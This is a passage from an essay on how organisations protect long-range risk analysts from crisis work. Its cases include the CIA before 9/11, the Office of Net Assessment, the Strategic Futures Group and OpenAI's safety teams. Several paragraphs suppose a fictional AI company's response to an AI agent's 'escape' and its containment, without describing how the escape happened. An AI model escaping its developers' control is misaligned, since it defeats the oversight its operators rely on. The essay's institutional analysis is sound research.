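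John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, defended the Center, telling the 9/11 Commission that its output as a whole "dramatically eclipsed" anything a new national estimate could have contained. His claim has some merit, because the Center's analysts and their colleagues had produced good papers on bin Ladin's political philosophy and al-Qaeda's way of operating, as well as hundreds of short articles for senior officials' morning briefings. McLaughlin also thought that comprehensive estimates took too long and that negotiation between agencies watered them down. But he conceded that most of the work of the Center's 30 to 40 analysts concerned intelligence collection.

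The Center's former leaders went further in their *Joint Response to Draft IG 9/11 Report* (2005), which the CIA later declassified. Cofer Black, Ben Bonk, Henry Crumpton and a colleague whose name the CIA removed were answering a draft report in which the agency's inspector general threatened them with disciplinary boards, so they had a strong incentive to stress how little choice they had. Their best evidence was an August 2001 report in which the inspector general had called the Center well managed and had not recommended more staff, but had quoted a manager who said that staff "go from crisis to crisis" and could not look at trends.

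The four also described a surge around New Year 2000, when the Center worked round the clock against expected terrorist attacks. The effort used up so much money that the Center's managers then spent a great deal of time looking for cuts of about 25% in non-staff spending. At about that time, they should have been following up leads from the alert, including some from an al-Qaeda meeting in Malaysia. By comparison, the week of recovery assumed in the arithmetic above looks optimistic.

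They also argued that more strategic analysis would have changed little, since policymakers already understood the threat and had given the CIA extraordinary powers against it. The 9/11 Commission disagreed. It accepted that Presidents Clinton and Bush knew bin Ladin was dangerous, but did not believe that they or their advisers understood how many people al-Qaeda might kill, or how soon. A week before the attacks, Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism chief, was still asking whether the government's leaders thought al-Qaeda was "a big deal". A national estimate would at least have forced those leaders to debate the question.

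With strategic analysis, the agencies might also have known what to look for. The 9/11 Commission's staff pointed out that the Center never analysed how terrorists could use a hijacked aircraft as a weapon. If it had, it could have seen that the plotters' main difficulty would be finding someone willing to die who could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been a warning sign. In August 2001, top CIA officials learned of the arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student in Minnesota, in a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but the news had no evident effect on warnings.

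This argument benefits from hindsight. In 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration considered the possibility of a suicide hijacking and judged it unlikely, so analysts with time to consider the right question could still get the answer wrong. The former leaders of the Center added that warnings based on reasoning alone seldom persuade anyone to spend large sums, citing the warnings about civil aviation in the 1995 and 1997 estimates.

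The case is good evidence that a formal reporting line to the top does not protect analysts' time, because the Center reported to the director but operations set its priorities. It is weaker evidence that embedding caused the failure. Budget cuts in the 1990s had reduced the number of analysts across the agencies, and the demand for daily reports took time from strategic work in other offices too. Beliefs also mattered, since the Center's head of analysis until 1999 played down the danger of catastrophic terrorism and might not have used a few spare analysts to study it. Some senior analysts had joined the Center to support operations, and the August 2001 inspection found them disappointed that managers seemed to be favouring long-term research.

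### How analysts spent their time after 2001

The attacks caused a much larger transfer. The *Washington Post* reported in November 2002 that the CIA had moved about 160 analysts from global political, economic and military trends to counterterrorism, according to a Hoover Institution article by Richard Russell, a critic of the agency. Russell feared that the CIA would miss the next danger while catching up with the last one. It is hard to call the transfer a mistake, since the CIA had assigned only three analysts full-time to bin Ladin's network in 1999. But the transferred analysts became counterterrorism specialists, so this was not really a surge, which is temporary by definition.

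The WMD Commission found in 2005 that the agencies often rewarded analysts for the number of pieces they wrote rather than for depth or quality. This resembles the situation in Holmström and Milgrom's model. According to the commission's chapter *Analysis*, one analyst said that an office with nothing in the President's Daily Brief had a bare cupboard. Technical assessments of weapons rarely got into the brief because they were too cumbersome for a short daily item. The analysts who wrote them probably concluded that the agencies placed little value on such work.

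One analyst of Iraq faced so many demands for current work that he gave up long-term research. He then stopped reading his daily intelligence reports and left a junior colleague, who knew nothing about Iraq's weapons, to pick out the interesting ones. The commission called this case unusually dramatic, but it shows that too much urgent work can eventually make the urgent work itself worse, because an analyst who stops reading soon has little worth putting in a daily brief.

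Heidenrich quotes another analyst, one of several hundred people surveyed in the intelligence agencies, who recalled having 60% of his time for long-term work about 15 years earlier and now had 20% to 25%. These figures are one person's estimate from memory, not an average. A minority of those surveyed thought they had enough time. The general complaint about lack of time is easier to trust than his figures, because managers and analysts across many agencies made it to more than one inquiry.

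Rob Johnston, the anthropologist who carried out that survey, told Statecraft in 2025 that the agencies still meet unexpected crises by moving people, which insiders call "Cleanup on aisle eight". In Tunisia, where the Arab Spring began, he guessed that perhaps a dozen analysts across all the American agencies had been following the country closely, and for a time the CIA had one person covering it half-time. No agency can keep a full team on every small country, so some of these moves are unavoidable. AI companies are in the same position, since they can't staff a permanent team for every way a model might misbehave.

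### Pandemic planners and a no-deal Brexit

Preparing for a possible near-term crisis can displace work on more distant risks, even if the crisis never happens. In 2018 and 2019 the British government prepared for a possible exit from the EU without an agreement, under a programme called Operation Yellowhammer. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in its first report, published in July 2024, that Yellowhammer had drawn people and resources away from pandemic planning, and that some of that work had stalled before the first cases of Covid-19 appeared in China at the end of 2019.

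Brexit and a pandemic were both hypothetical emergencies, and the same kind of official could plan for either. But Brexit had a date on which ministers were certain to face questions, and March and Simon would have expected people to put it first, as they did. In an AI company, a product launch or a new law coming into force could similarly draw analysts away from long-horizon work even without an incident, so a rule that protects them only in a crisis would not prevent this.

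It's hard to say how much harm the transfer did, because the inquiry also found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic by concentrating its plans on influenza. If the planners had stayed where they were, they might have spent much of 2019 improving a plan that did not fit Covid-19. Protecting analysts' time gives them a chance to find mistakes in their assumptions, but they still have to look for them.

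### Limits on surges

The case for limiting how many analysts can be reassigned to a crisis rests on simulations and on studies of manufacturers. A direct test on risk analysts would be better evidence, but nobody has run one. In *Past the Tipping Point*, Repenning, Gonçalves and Black (2001) drew on more than five years of research inside large American companies. They advised managers to keep some people unassigned, because a company that plans to use all its engineers all the time has nobody to send when something goes wrong.

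They also wanted a fixed limit on how many products could enter detailed design, with no exceptions. They expected managers with any discretion to keep making exceptions that seemed justified at the time, until the limit had no effect. A rule that the company will move at most two of its eight analysts to urgent work "except in serious emergencies" has this weakness, because the head of research is likely to treat any emergency as serious. A better rule would let only the board's risk committee lift the limit, and only until a stated date. A separate unit would then have some of the protection of reporting to the board without having to report to it.

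Repenning and colleagues also made a recommendation that takes fewer resources. In the companies they studied, managers took engineers from one product to rescue another and left the first product's schedule unchanged. They told managers to revise every affected plan as soon as they moved anyone. In the fictional company, when two analysts leave for four weeks, the head of research would write down the new completion date for the 2029 study and send it to whoever is expecting the study. That leaves a dated record of the delay and who is responsible for it. Executives may still decide that the crisis matters more, and sometimes they'll be right.

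An AI company may prefer to give its analysts more AI tools rather than more colleagues. The tools could save a lot of time on summaries and transcripts. But Repenning and colleagues warn that a new tool at first takes time from an overloaded team, because people have to learn to use it and check what it produces. The company should therefore introduce such tools in a quiet month, before it needs them in a crisis.

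### Reserved time

Reserving a day or two a week for long-range work has less support than reserving people. Giving all eight analysts two protected days a week would protect only 40% of the team's time, split into short stretches. Exempting six of them from urgent work would protect at least 75% and let those six work for weeks without interruption.

Even a separate group can lose the time set aside for long-range work. By 2007 the National Intelligence Council had a unit of analysts on rotation for such work, much as the WMD Commission had recommended. But Heidenrich reports that Robert Hutchings, a former chairman of the council, worried that the council's staff had become too involved in current work for the president's daily briefing. A prestigious reader can evidently draw analysts away from long-range work without anyone ordering them to switch.

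Reserved time is also hard to fund. Johnston told Statecraft that an agency gets "blank stares" if it asks congressional committees for money to free two hours of every analyst's day for thinking. Legislators want to know what they will have to show for it. An analyst could answer by naming the study the hours will produce and the decision it should inform, which is easier to defend than unspecified thinking time.

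### Different rewards

The evidence that agencies reward analysts for how many reports they write is stronger than the evidence for any particular remedy. The WMD Commission heard this complaint across many agencies, and Holmström and Milgrom explain why such rewards would draw effort away from long studies. But neither source shows what happened when an agency stopped counting reports.

Counting long studies as well would probably not solve the problem. Heidenrich warns against measuring progress by the number of "strategic" reports an office produces, because analysts would produce more of what they already wrote under a new label. Holmström and Milgrom's model points towards counting less. For example, a promotion panel could ignore the number of incident reports an analyst has written and read one of her studies in full, along with comments from people who had to use it to make a decision.

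Companies also tend to undervalue people who prevent emergencies. A senior manager told Repenning and colleagues that when somebody rescues a late change at the last minute, "we make a hero out of that person", and everyone else notices. The engineer who spent months preventing such problems gets no comparable attention, because nothing went wrong. In an AI company, the analyst who worked through the weekend of the escape will quickly become well known. Her manager could at least give equal credit to the colleague who wrote the scenario in the spring that helped the company recognise the behaviour.

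### What analysts learn from a crisis

Keeping long-horizon analysts out of every crisis would be a mistake. AI escapes are still rare, and an analyst who watches the response to one will see which safeguards people switched off because they were inconvenient and how long it took anyone to believe the first alarm. Seeing this should improve her forecasts for 2029.

Crisis work also has uses that nobody planned. Matt Hancock, the British health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that the country came within hours of running out of medicines for intensive care, and that only preparations for a no-deal Brexit had prevented this. The claim is plausible because both emergencies threatened the supply of medicines, though he was defending his own department's record. Similarly, analysts who help contain one escaped AI agent may develop methods that help contain the next.

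Even Heidenrich, who complains at length about the neglect of long-range work, opposes putting analysts back into isolation. But an analyst probably learns much more from her first crisis than from her tenth, and she learns little from any of them without time to think afterwards. The Counterterrorist Center had more experience of terrorist crises than almost anyone. The *Joint Response to Draft IG 9/11 Report* quotes the August 2001 inspection, which found that officials regarded the Center as the leading source of expertise on terrorism but worried that its analysts had no time to spot trends in the flood of information. If the fictional company picks two analysts by lot for each of twelve crises a year, each analyst will see about three crises firsthand and have about forty weeks to work out what they meant.

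## Whether separate units are heard and how long they last

Even with forty free weeks a year, an analyst needs readers for her work and a unit that lasts until her forecasts can be checked. Separate units have a patchy record on both. A defence secretary closed the most celebrated one by memo after 51 years under two permanent directors.

### Andrew Marshall's office

The Office of Net Assessment was the Pentagon's internal think tank, and it usually looked 20 to 30 years ahead. Defence Secretary James Schlesinger set it up in 1973 under Andrew Marshall, his former colleague at the RAND Corporation. Marshall ran it from 16 November 1973 until 5 January 2015, according to the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026). ("Department of War" has been the Pentagon's second name since September 2025.) He worked for twelve defence secretaries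 in those 41 years.

A net assessment compares two sides' military strength, how it is changing and where each side may gain an advantage. Marshall's staff could therefore study American forces alongside Soviet ones. Willmoore Kendall had complained that Kent's analysts could not do this. The New York Times (2025) put the office's staff at about a dozen people and its budget at $10 million to $20 million a year. Much of the budget paid for studies by outside researchers.

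Marshall was able to keep urgent work away partly because his office ran no operations, wrote no daily brief and approved no budgets. For most of its existence it answered directly to the secretary, so lower officials could not assign it work. With a staff of a dozen, it was hardly worth taking people from in a crisis. The outside researchers had other employers, so the Pentagon could not reassign them.

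Marshall also avoided recommendations. He thought of a net assessment as a diagnosis and left the treatment to the secretary, which kept his office out of many fights over weapons and money. According to CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), a defence of the office from a Washington think tank, he told his staff to be "relentlessly skeptical" of conventional wisdom. The staff sent their findings straight to senior leaders so that nobody in between could block or dilute them.

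The drawback was that the studies had few readers. The political scientist Eliot Cohen, quoted in The New York Times, wrote that some went to "only one or two consumers". One reader is enough if he is the defence secretary and acts on what he reads. But secretaries in Marshall's time stayed a little over three years on average, and a secret study that one secretary admired was of little use to the next unless somebody showed it to him.

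### What the studies changed

Marshall's best-known argument was that the Soviet military consumed a much larger share of the country's output than the 6–8% the CIA estimated in the early 1970s. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate to 11–13%. If the Soviet economy was under that much strain, the United States could choose weapons that would cost the Soviet Union more to counter than they cost the United States to build. Bombers were the standard example, because the Soviet Union had an enormous border to defend against them. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, adopted the approach in the 1980s under the name "competitive strategies".

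In 1992 the office circulated an assessment by staff member Andrew Krepinevich, who argued that precision weapons and sensor networks would transform warfare. The American armed forces debated this "revolution in military affairs" for the next decade.

CNAS also credits the office with seeing in the 1990s, long before most of Washington, that China meant to challenge the American-led order. This was half a success by Kent's standard, under which a warning is complete only when the official acts on it. The Pentagon did not put competition with China at the centre of its published strategy until 2018, and it spent much of the time in between fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

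It is hard to say how much of this the office caused. The CIA revised its Soviet figures largely because it had obtained better information about Soviet prices, and many other people were writing about precision weapons. Many of the office's studies are still secret. Its admirers may well be right about its value, but many of them once worked there and so are not impartial. Roll Call's *Pentagon Think Tank Moved in Org Chart Shuffle* describes a wide network of the office's alumni in Washington's defence think tanks, some of which also got part of their funding from its contracts.

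Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, thought the office was wasting money. He had pursued it over its contracts for several years, and in February 2025 he wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that it was "not performing its mission for the taxpayer", according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists*. He asked for information on a decade of contracts and on the net assessments the office had produced since 2007, in effect asking for proof that it still produced them.

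That is the old worry about drift, and the office was badly placed to answer it. The New York Times notes that it often took on high-risk research that others in the Pentagon would not, and that some of this work produced no tangible or immediate result. An office with secret studies, no deadlines and almost no readers can't easily show a sceptical senator that its failures are normal for research of that kind. The features that protected it from daily requests also meant that few people saw its work and might have vouched for it. A unit in an AI company could protect itself by keeping a plain list of its studies, the decision each one was meant to inform and what happened to that decision.

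### Down to an under secretary and back

Some officials had considered abolishing the office once before, in 2013, when the Pentagon's budget was under pressure. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel on 10 October that this would be "a serious error", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Keep Net Assessment Office Open*.

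Hagel kept the office, but in December he put Marshall under James Miller, the under secretary for policy, ending forty years of reporting directly to the secretary. Randy Forbes, the Virginia Republican who had led the letter, called this a "truly foolish decision" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senior HASC Official Pushes Back on Office of Net Assessment Moves* and said it would expose the office to political pressure. Kent would have agreed, because an under secretary for policy has policies to defend, and the office existed partly to ask whether those policies would still make sense in twenty years.

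A year later Congress overruled Hagel. Section 904 of the defence act for fiscal 2015 required the secretary to "establish and maintain an independent organization" for net assessment. Its head was to report to the secretary "without intervening authority" and could send him views without any other official's approval. When James Baker, a retired Air Force officer, took over in May 2015, he reported directly to the new secretary, Ashton Carter.

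Forbes was soon unhappy again, and Defense Daily reported that he accused Carter's staff of restricting the office to short-term threats when it had traditionally looked 10, 15 or 20 years ahead. A congressional source said Carter had talked of focusing it more on day-to-day issues. Carter's spokeswoman replied that Carter wanted the work to stay focused on the future but to have "present relevance", and wanted Baker's help in thinking through the long-term consequences of near-term decisions.

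Carter's request was reasonable, and most advocates of placing analysts near decision makers would have welcomed it. A secretary who reads an office's work is likely to make such a request. The law had restored the office's reporting line to the secretary, but it could not stop the secretary from asking for something sooner.

### Closed by memo

Hegseth abolished the office on 13 March 2025, five weeks after Grassley's letter. Under a memo obtained by Breaking Defense, civilian staff were to move to other "mission critical positions", military staff were to return to their services for new postings, and the Pentagon was to cancel the office's contracts. Hegseth's spokesman said the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges".

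The closure absorbed the whole unit at once and, unlike a surge, had no return date. Less than three weeks later, Yang (2025) argued in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* that it redirected the Pentagon towards short-term priorities and would help China in the long run.

Hegseth also gave his deputy 30 days to plan how to rebuild the office to match his priorities. The *Washington Post* reported on 24 October 2025 that he had restored the office but downgraded it, and it returned with a smaller budget. A small net assessment office most likely exists again, under a head who no longer ranks among the secretary's principal advisers, although the Pentagon's official list of senior posts seems to contradict this. The August 2026 edition, by the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office, still puts the director of net assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions" and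 does not mention a revival. But that section also covers posts that have only lost rank, and the list is not meant to include every office.

The seven-month closure was short, but probably long enough to do lasting damage. Some staff who had taken other jobs in the spring would not have come back in the autumn, and an outside researcher whose contract ended in March had to find other work.

### How Kent's old office lost its readers

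Kent's Office of National Estimates ended in the same year that the Office of Net Assessment began, and some of the same people were involved in both events. The CIA had created Kent's office in 1950 to write estimates on behalf of all the intelligence agencies. A small staff wrote the drafts, a board of senior figures reviewed them, and neither group had to produce daily reports. The office was about as close to Kent's ideal as any American office came.

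Presidents stopped needing Kent's board well before it closed. It lost its fixed place on the agenda when Eisenhower left office. In June 1964 the board told the CIA's director that the loss of South Vietnam and Laos would probably not bring the rest of Southeast Asia quickly under communist control. This judgment contradicted one of the main arguments for fighting in Vietnam. It turned out to be largely correct but made little difference to President Johnson's decisions.

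President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, valued the estimates even less. Kissinger found them bland and preferred to see the evidence and draw his own conclusions. The office also fell out with the Pentagon. In a 1969 draft estimate of Soviet forces, it doubted that Moscow was seeking the ability to destroy American missiles in a first strike. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird had been telling Congress the opposite. After Laird's office objected, the CIA's director, Richard Helms, removed the passage, and the State Department's intelligence bureau put the same view back as a footnote.

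The analysts in that dispute were as separate from the officials who used their work as Kent wanted, but they had no protection from their own director, who decided what the final text contained and had to get along with the defence secretary. An AI company's separate unit would be in the same position if the chief risk officer could edit its studies before anyone else saw them.

Schlesinger was the CIA's director for a few months in 1973 before he moved to the Pentagon and hired Marshall. His successor at the CIA, William Colby, abolished the estimates office that autumn. Colby later wrote that he had sensed an "ivory-tower mentality" among its board, too many of whom had spent their careers at the agency and had settled views on disputes with the Pentagon. He also complained that if he wanted to know about China, he had to assemble a roomful of specialists who each knew one part of the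 subject.

Colby replaced the office with about a dozen national intelligence officers. Each was responsible for one region or subject, knew the policymakers who dealt with it, and borrowed people from the agencies to draft estimates. This gave officials one person to call, which was probably what they had wanted. But an officer working alone with almost no staff could do little to resist urgent requests and had no board of colleagues to challenge a weak draft. By 1980 the CIA had gathered the officers into a National Intelligence Council, which partly restored the collective body Colby had abolished.

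The estimates office lasted 23 years. For perhaps the last ten, its most important readers mostly ignored it, but its charter and budget kept it going. A unit's survival is therefore poor evidence that anyone is listening to it. A company that wants to know whether its executives listen to a unit should ask them which of the unit's studies they remember.

### The end of the Strategic Futures Group

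The Strategic Futures Group worked for the same National Intelligence Council half a century later. Its main product was *Global Trends*, a public report, published every four years, on how the world might look in a couple of decades. The group did much the same job, in the same place, as the unit that the WMD Commission had proposed in Recommendation 6, and it was probably the successor to the council's 2007 long-range unit. But *Global Trends* first appeared in 1997, eight years before the Commission reported, so the group's best-known work did not come from Recommendation 6.

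*Global Trends* had far more readers than a typical net assessment, but a large readership isn't enough to make a forecast effective. The January 2017 edition included a scenario in which a pandemic in 2023 sharply reduced global travel. Covid-19 arrived three years earlier, and there is little sign that the scenario had improved American preparations. The report was written for a general audience, so no particular official had to act on it.

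Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced the end of the group in August 2025 as part of a reorganisation of her office (ODNI). ODNI (2025) called the reorganisation "a historic transformation". In its fact sheet, ODNI alleged that the group had neglected its purpose and that officials had used it to push "a partisan political agenda". Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 *Global Trends* and concluded that it broke professional standards to promote an agenda contrary to "all of the current President's national security priorities".

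ODNI quoted nothing from the draft and did not say which standards the draft had broken. Analysts can be partisan, but the comparison with the president's priorities proves very little about whether these analysts were. A forecast about the 2040s may conflict with a president's priorities because its authors dislike him or because the priorities rest on a mistake, and readers would need to see the text and its evidence to tell which. If Gabbard had published the draft with her reviewers' objections, outsiders could have judged for themselves.

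ODNI did not try to show that it cut the Strategic Futures Group to save money. In the same document it estimated the savings from several other cuts, from $7 million a year for a centre on foreign influence to $40 million for closing a university, but it gave no figure for the group. It also announced that the agencies' advanced research arm would work on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts that "may or may not be relevant". So the group probably had little support left among senior leaders, whatever the quality of its draft.

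The unit had also just lost the people best placed to defend it. In May Gabbard had dismissed the council's acting chairman and his deputy, soon after the council contradicted the administration's account of links between Venezuela's government and a criminal gang. Her office accused the council's former leaders of leaking secrets and of partisanship. Even without knowing who was right, analysts elsewhere in the government could conclude that contradicting the president might put their jobs at risk.

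### Whether a law protects a unit

Gabbard's office could end the group as part of an internal reorganisation. Congress had required the Pentagon to have an Office of Net Assessment, but Hegseth closed it anyway. Unless a later Congress had repealed that requirement, section 904, the Pentagon was breaking the law from March 2025 until a successor office opened. That may help explain why, on the day he abolished the office, Hegseth also ordered a plan for rebuilding it, although he gave no such reason.

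Section 904 was two short paragraphs long. It required an office and a reporting line but set no minimum staff or budget, so a secretary could comply with an office of three people. It also gave the director no fixed term and did not require the secretary to tell Congress before closing the office.

A much stronger law governs the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions before the armed services rely on them. Like long-horizon analysts, its staff assess colleagues' projects and often bring unwelcome news. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), Congress created it in 1983, after failures such as the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam, and made it report to both the defence secretary and Congress.

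On 27 May 2025 Hegseth severely cut the Department of Defense's operational testing office. He wrote in the department's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there. The word "non-statutory" matters to anyone drafting a risk unit's charter, because once a law lists an office's duties, a hostile executive can treat everything else the office does as surplus. Long-horizon work is especially exposed because its most useful studies are often on subjects the law's drafters did not foresee.

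Counts of the cut to the Pentagon's testing office differ. Tables in the Government Accountability Office's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025 and 30 a month later. Senator Warren's office, citing another part of the same audit, gives 126 and 30. Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* reports a fall from 94 to 46, but it counts people rather than posts and includes military staff. On any of these counts, the testing office lost at least half its posts or staff, and its budget fell by almost 80%.

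Like Repenning's engineers, the remaining staff were overloaded. According to GAO, they took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though GAO found several reasons for the drop. Hegseth had also ended the office's contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that managed the Pentagon's test data, and for about two months staff could not access the data. The office was still legally required to evaluate weapons but had lost much of the information it needed to do so.

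Congress tried to repair the damage through legislation. It required the secretary to request enough money each year for the office to do its job, but did not specify an amount. It also asked for a report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The office had not delivered one by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

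By the end of July 2026 the office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its public website. As Terrill (2026) explains in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, the law requires the office to publish them, but readers now need a Defence Department access card. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That worry is plausible, but it hardly explains removing reports that had been public for years and that any serious adversary had presumably copied.

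Still, the testing office has fared better than the Office of Net Assessment. It never closed, and its authorised civilian posts had recovered from 30 to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO. Because the office's duties were set in law, auditors could measure the cuts against them, and members of Congress could demand answers by a fixed date. Nobody has published a comparable account of what the Pentagon lost when the Office of Net Assessment closed.

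Australia went further and wrote analysts' independence into law. A royal commission under the judge Robert Hope recommended a central assessment agency, and Parliament passed an act creating the Office of National Assessments in 1977. The office's relationship with the prime minister closely matched Kent's division of labour. Its head reported to the prime minister, who could ask for work on a subject, but under the act nobody could direct the head on what an assessment should conclude.

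The Iraq war tested the office's independence. A parliamentary committee later found that its judgments about Iraq's weapons had become much firmer in mid-September 2002, as the American and British governments pressed their case. The committee suggested that the office might, perhaps unconsciously, have been responding to "policy running strong". The Defence Intelligence Organisation, part of the defence department, stayed more sceptical. A separate inquiry by the former diplomat Philip Flood found no evidence of political pressure on either agency. Both findings can be true, because Kent worried about analysts who adjust their judgments without being pressured, and a law that forbids ministers to dictate conclusions can't stop analysts from noticing which ones ministers would like.

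The Australian office lasted 41 years, through changes of government in both directions. When it ended in December 2018, Parliament replaced it with a larger Office of National Intelligence whose head has similar legal independence. A prime minister could have abolished the original office only by winning a vote in both houses. American law also required an office of net assessment, but the Australian act created a specific institution with a head whom the executive could not simply reassign.

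Legislatures can undermine their own laws too. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment without repealing the law that created it. A law meant to preserve an office's work as well as its name would have to set in law the things Hegseth was able to change. It might set a minimum number of analysts, guarantee access to named kinds of data, and make the executive explain any large cut to the legislature before it takes effect. An AI company's board can adopt the same terms by resolution. The board can also repeal them, so the terms should at least require a recorded vote for repeal, because directors may find that more embarrassing than letting a budget shrink.

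### One friend at the top

Twelve defence secretaries tolerated Marshall, the usual example of an analyst protected by his sponsors, but more than one considered moving or closing his office, and the secretary was the person most able to close it. In 1997 William Cohen planned to move the office to the National Defense University, outside the Pentagon, but dropped the idea after its supporters protested. Most of those supporters were outside the secretary's office. Marshall had spent decades training young officers and academics, and by 2013 enough of them had influence in Congress and think tanks to make closing the office awkward.

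By 2025 much of that support had gone. Marshall died in 2019, and Forbes had left Congress in 2017. Grassley, the best-known senator taking an interest in the office, belonged to the president's party and doubted that the office should exist. The office's low cost had also protected it. CNAS calls its research money "budget dust", which few secretaries would bother to cut, but a small budget stops being a protection when someone wants to make a point about waste.

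The Strategic Futures Group and Kent's old office depended even more on the person directly above them. When that person was replaced or stopped wanting their work, neither had a supporter powerful enough to save it. If the chief risk officer who sponsors the fictional company's separate unit leaves in the spring, the unit's head will have a few months at most to persuade the successor to keep it. The successor will not have created the unit and may have promised the chief executive savings.

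The head could prepare for this by making sure at least one director, and one executive who runs something, already reads the unit's work and would miss it. It also helps to give each new executive something useful early, such as a short study of a decision due that year. This takes two of the eight analysts away from longer projects for perhaps a month. Marshall could be aloof because he started under a secretary who already admired him, and a unit without such a supporter should probably not imitate him.

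### The units nobody remembers

Marshall's example may also mislead because luck alone could explain why his office lasted. Twelve new secretaries took office while he was director. Suppose that each had a one-in-five chance of closing the office, whatever its merits. The chance of surviving all twelve would be 0.8 to the twelfth power, or about 7%. If a hundred governments had set up identical offices, about seven would have lasted as long as Marshall's by luck. Historians who studied only those seven would find discreet directors and small budgets and recommend both, although the directors of the other 93 may have been just as discreet.

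The Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's list gives a rough idea of how long Pentagon posts usually last. None of the other posts in its section on former positions kept one title for as long as the director of net assessment did, and several lasted less than four years. For example, the Pentagon created an assistant secretaryship for policy and plans in July 1993. The Harvard scholar Graham Allison took the job in August and left the following March, and the post ended on the day he left. The comparison is loose because most of these posts were for managers, not analysts.

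A fair test would list every long-range unit that governments and companies had set up, and compare where they placed the units that closed within two years with where they placed those that lasted longer. Without such a list, the safest evidence comes from changes within a single unit, because its fame doesn't affect the comparison of one year with the next. In May and June of 2025, the testing office still had the same law and mission, and only its resources and leadership had changed. Its experience is better evidence of what a statute can protect than Marshall's 41 years are, although it is only one office.

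## What AI companies have tried

OpenAI has set up and closed several long-range teams since 2023, so its record also allows before-and-after comparisons within one organisation. Superalignment, the best known, lasted about ten months, and Mission Alignment about sixteen.

OpenAI first divided its safety work roughly by how far ahead each team had to look. According to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), the company's head of trust and safety stepped down in July 2023, and it gave up looking for a successor and replaced the division with three teams. Safety Systems would work on deploying models safely, Preparedness would assess new models, and Superalignment, which had no product to launch, would work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The WMD Commission had wanted much the same separation for its long-range unit.

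The table includes the teams that followed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

| OpenAI team | Head and reporting line | Remit | Lifespan and fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike | Controlling AI systems more capable than people | July 2023 to May 2024; closed when both heads left |
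| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage, a senior adviser | Whether the company and the world were ready for AGI | Closed in October 2024; other teams took its staff and projects |
| Mission Alignment (six or seven people) | Joshua Achiam, under the chief executive | Explaining and promoting the company's mission | September 2024 to early 2026; staff moved to other teams |
| Chief futurist (one post) | Achiam | How AI would change society, the economy and security | February to July 2026; Achiam left |
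| Strategic Futures | Dean Ball, under the chief strategy officer | Policy on catastrophic risk, self-improving AI, jobs and relations with governments | Began in July 2026; Ball still led it in November |
| Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry, then others; since mid-2026, subject leads under the head of safety | Dangerous abilities of new models | Began in 2023; OpenAI denies that it closed in July 2026 |

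### A fifth of the computing power

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI. It also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. That amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's total computing power rose tenfold over the four years, the team's share would fall to 2%. Even that would have been a lot for a small research team, but the promise set no yearly schedule and gave nobody outside management the job of enforcing it.

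Former staff later said that the team never came close to getting its share of computing power and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. When Leike left in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was leaving after a long disagreement with the company's leaders, but he was one of the two people best placed to know. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that he agreed the company had a lot more to do.

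Superalignment's researchers lacked the computing power to run their experiments. This was a different problem from absorption, because they kept their time and their subject. They controlled their tasking but not their funding, so a rule against reassigning them would not have helped.

The team's sponsor, Sutskever, had also lost most of his influence. He joined other directors in dismissing Altman in November 2023, but Altman returned within days. Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that Sutskever and Leike left within hours of each other. OpenAI closed the team the same week.

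The losses went beyond one team. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were still there. It quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI until that spring and so had been a long-horizon analyst in the strict sense. He thought the departures were uncoordinated and that people were "individually giving up". Kokotajlo was by then a public critic of OpenAI, and the count leaves out anyone hired as a replacement. But losing nearly half of a small group of specialists would disrupt any long study, even if the company quickly replaced everyone who left.

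### From AGI Readiness to a chief futurist

Brundage's AGI Readiness team studied whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready, and that he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial. He wanted more freedom to publish and more time for questions that affect the whole industry, and he did not say he had been pushed out.

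OpenAI then divided up the AGI Readiness team. Its economists, who had recently been part of that team, moved under a new chief economist. Brundage said he was working with Achiam to hand some of the long-range projects to Mission Alignment, a team with a different main job.

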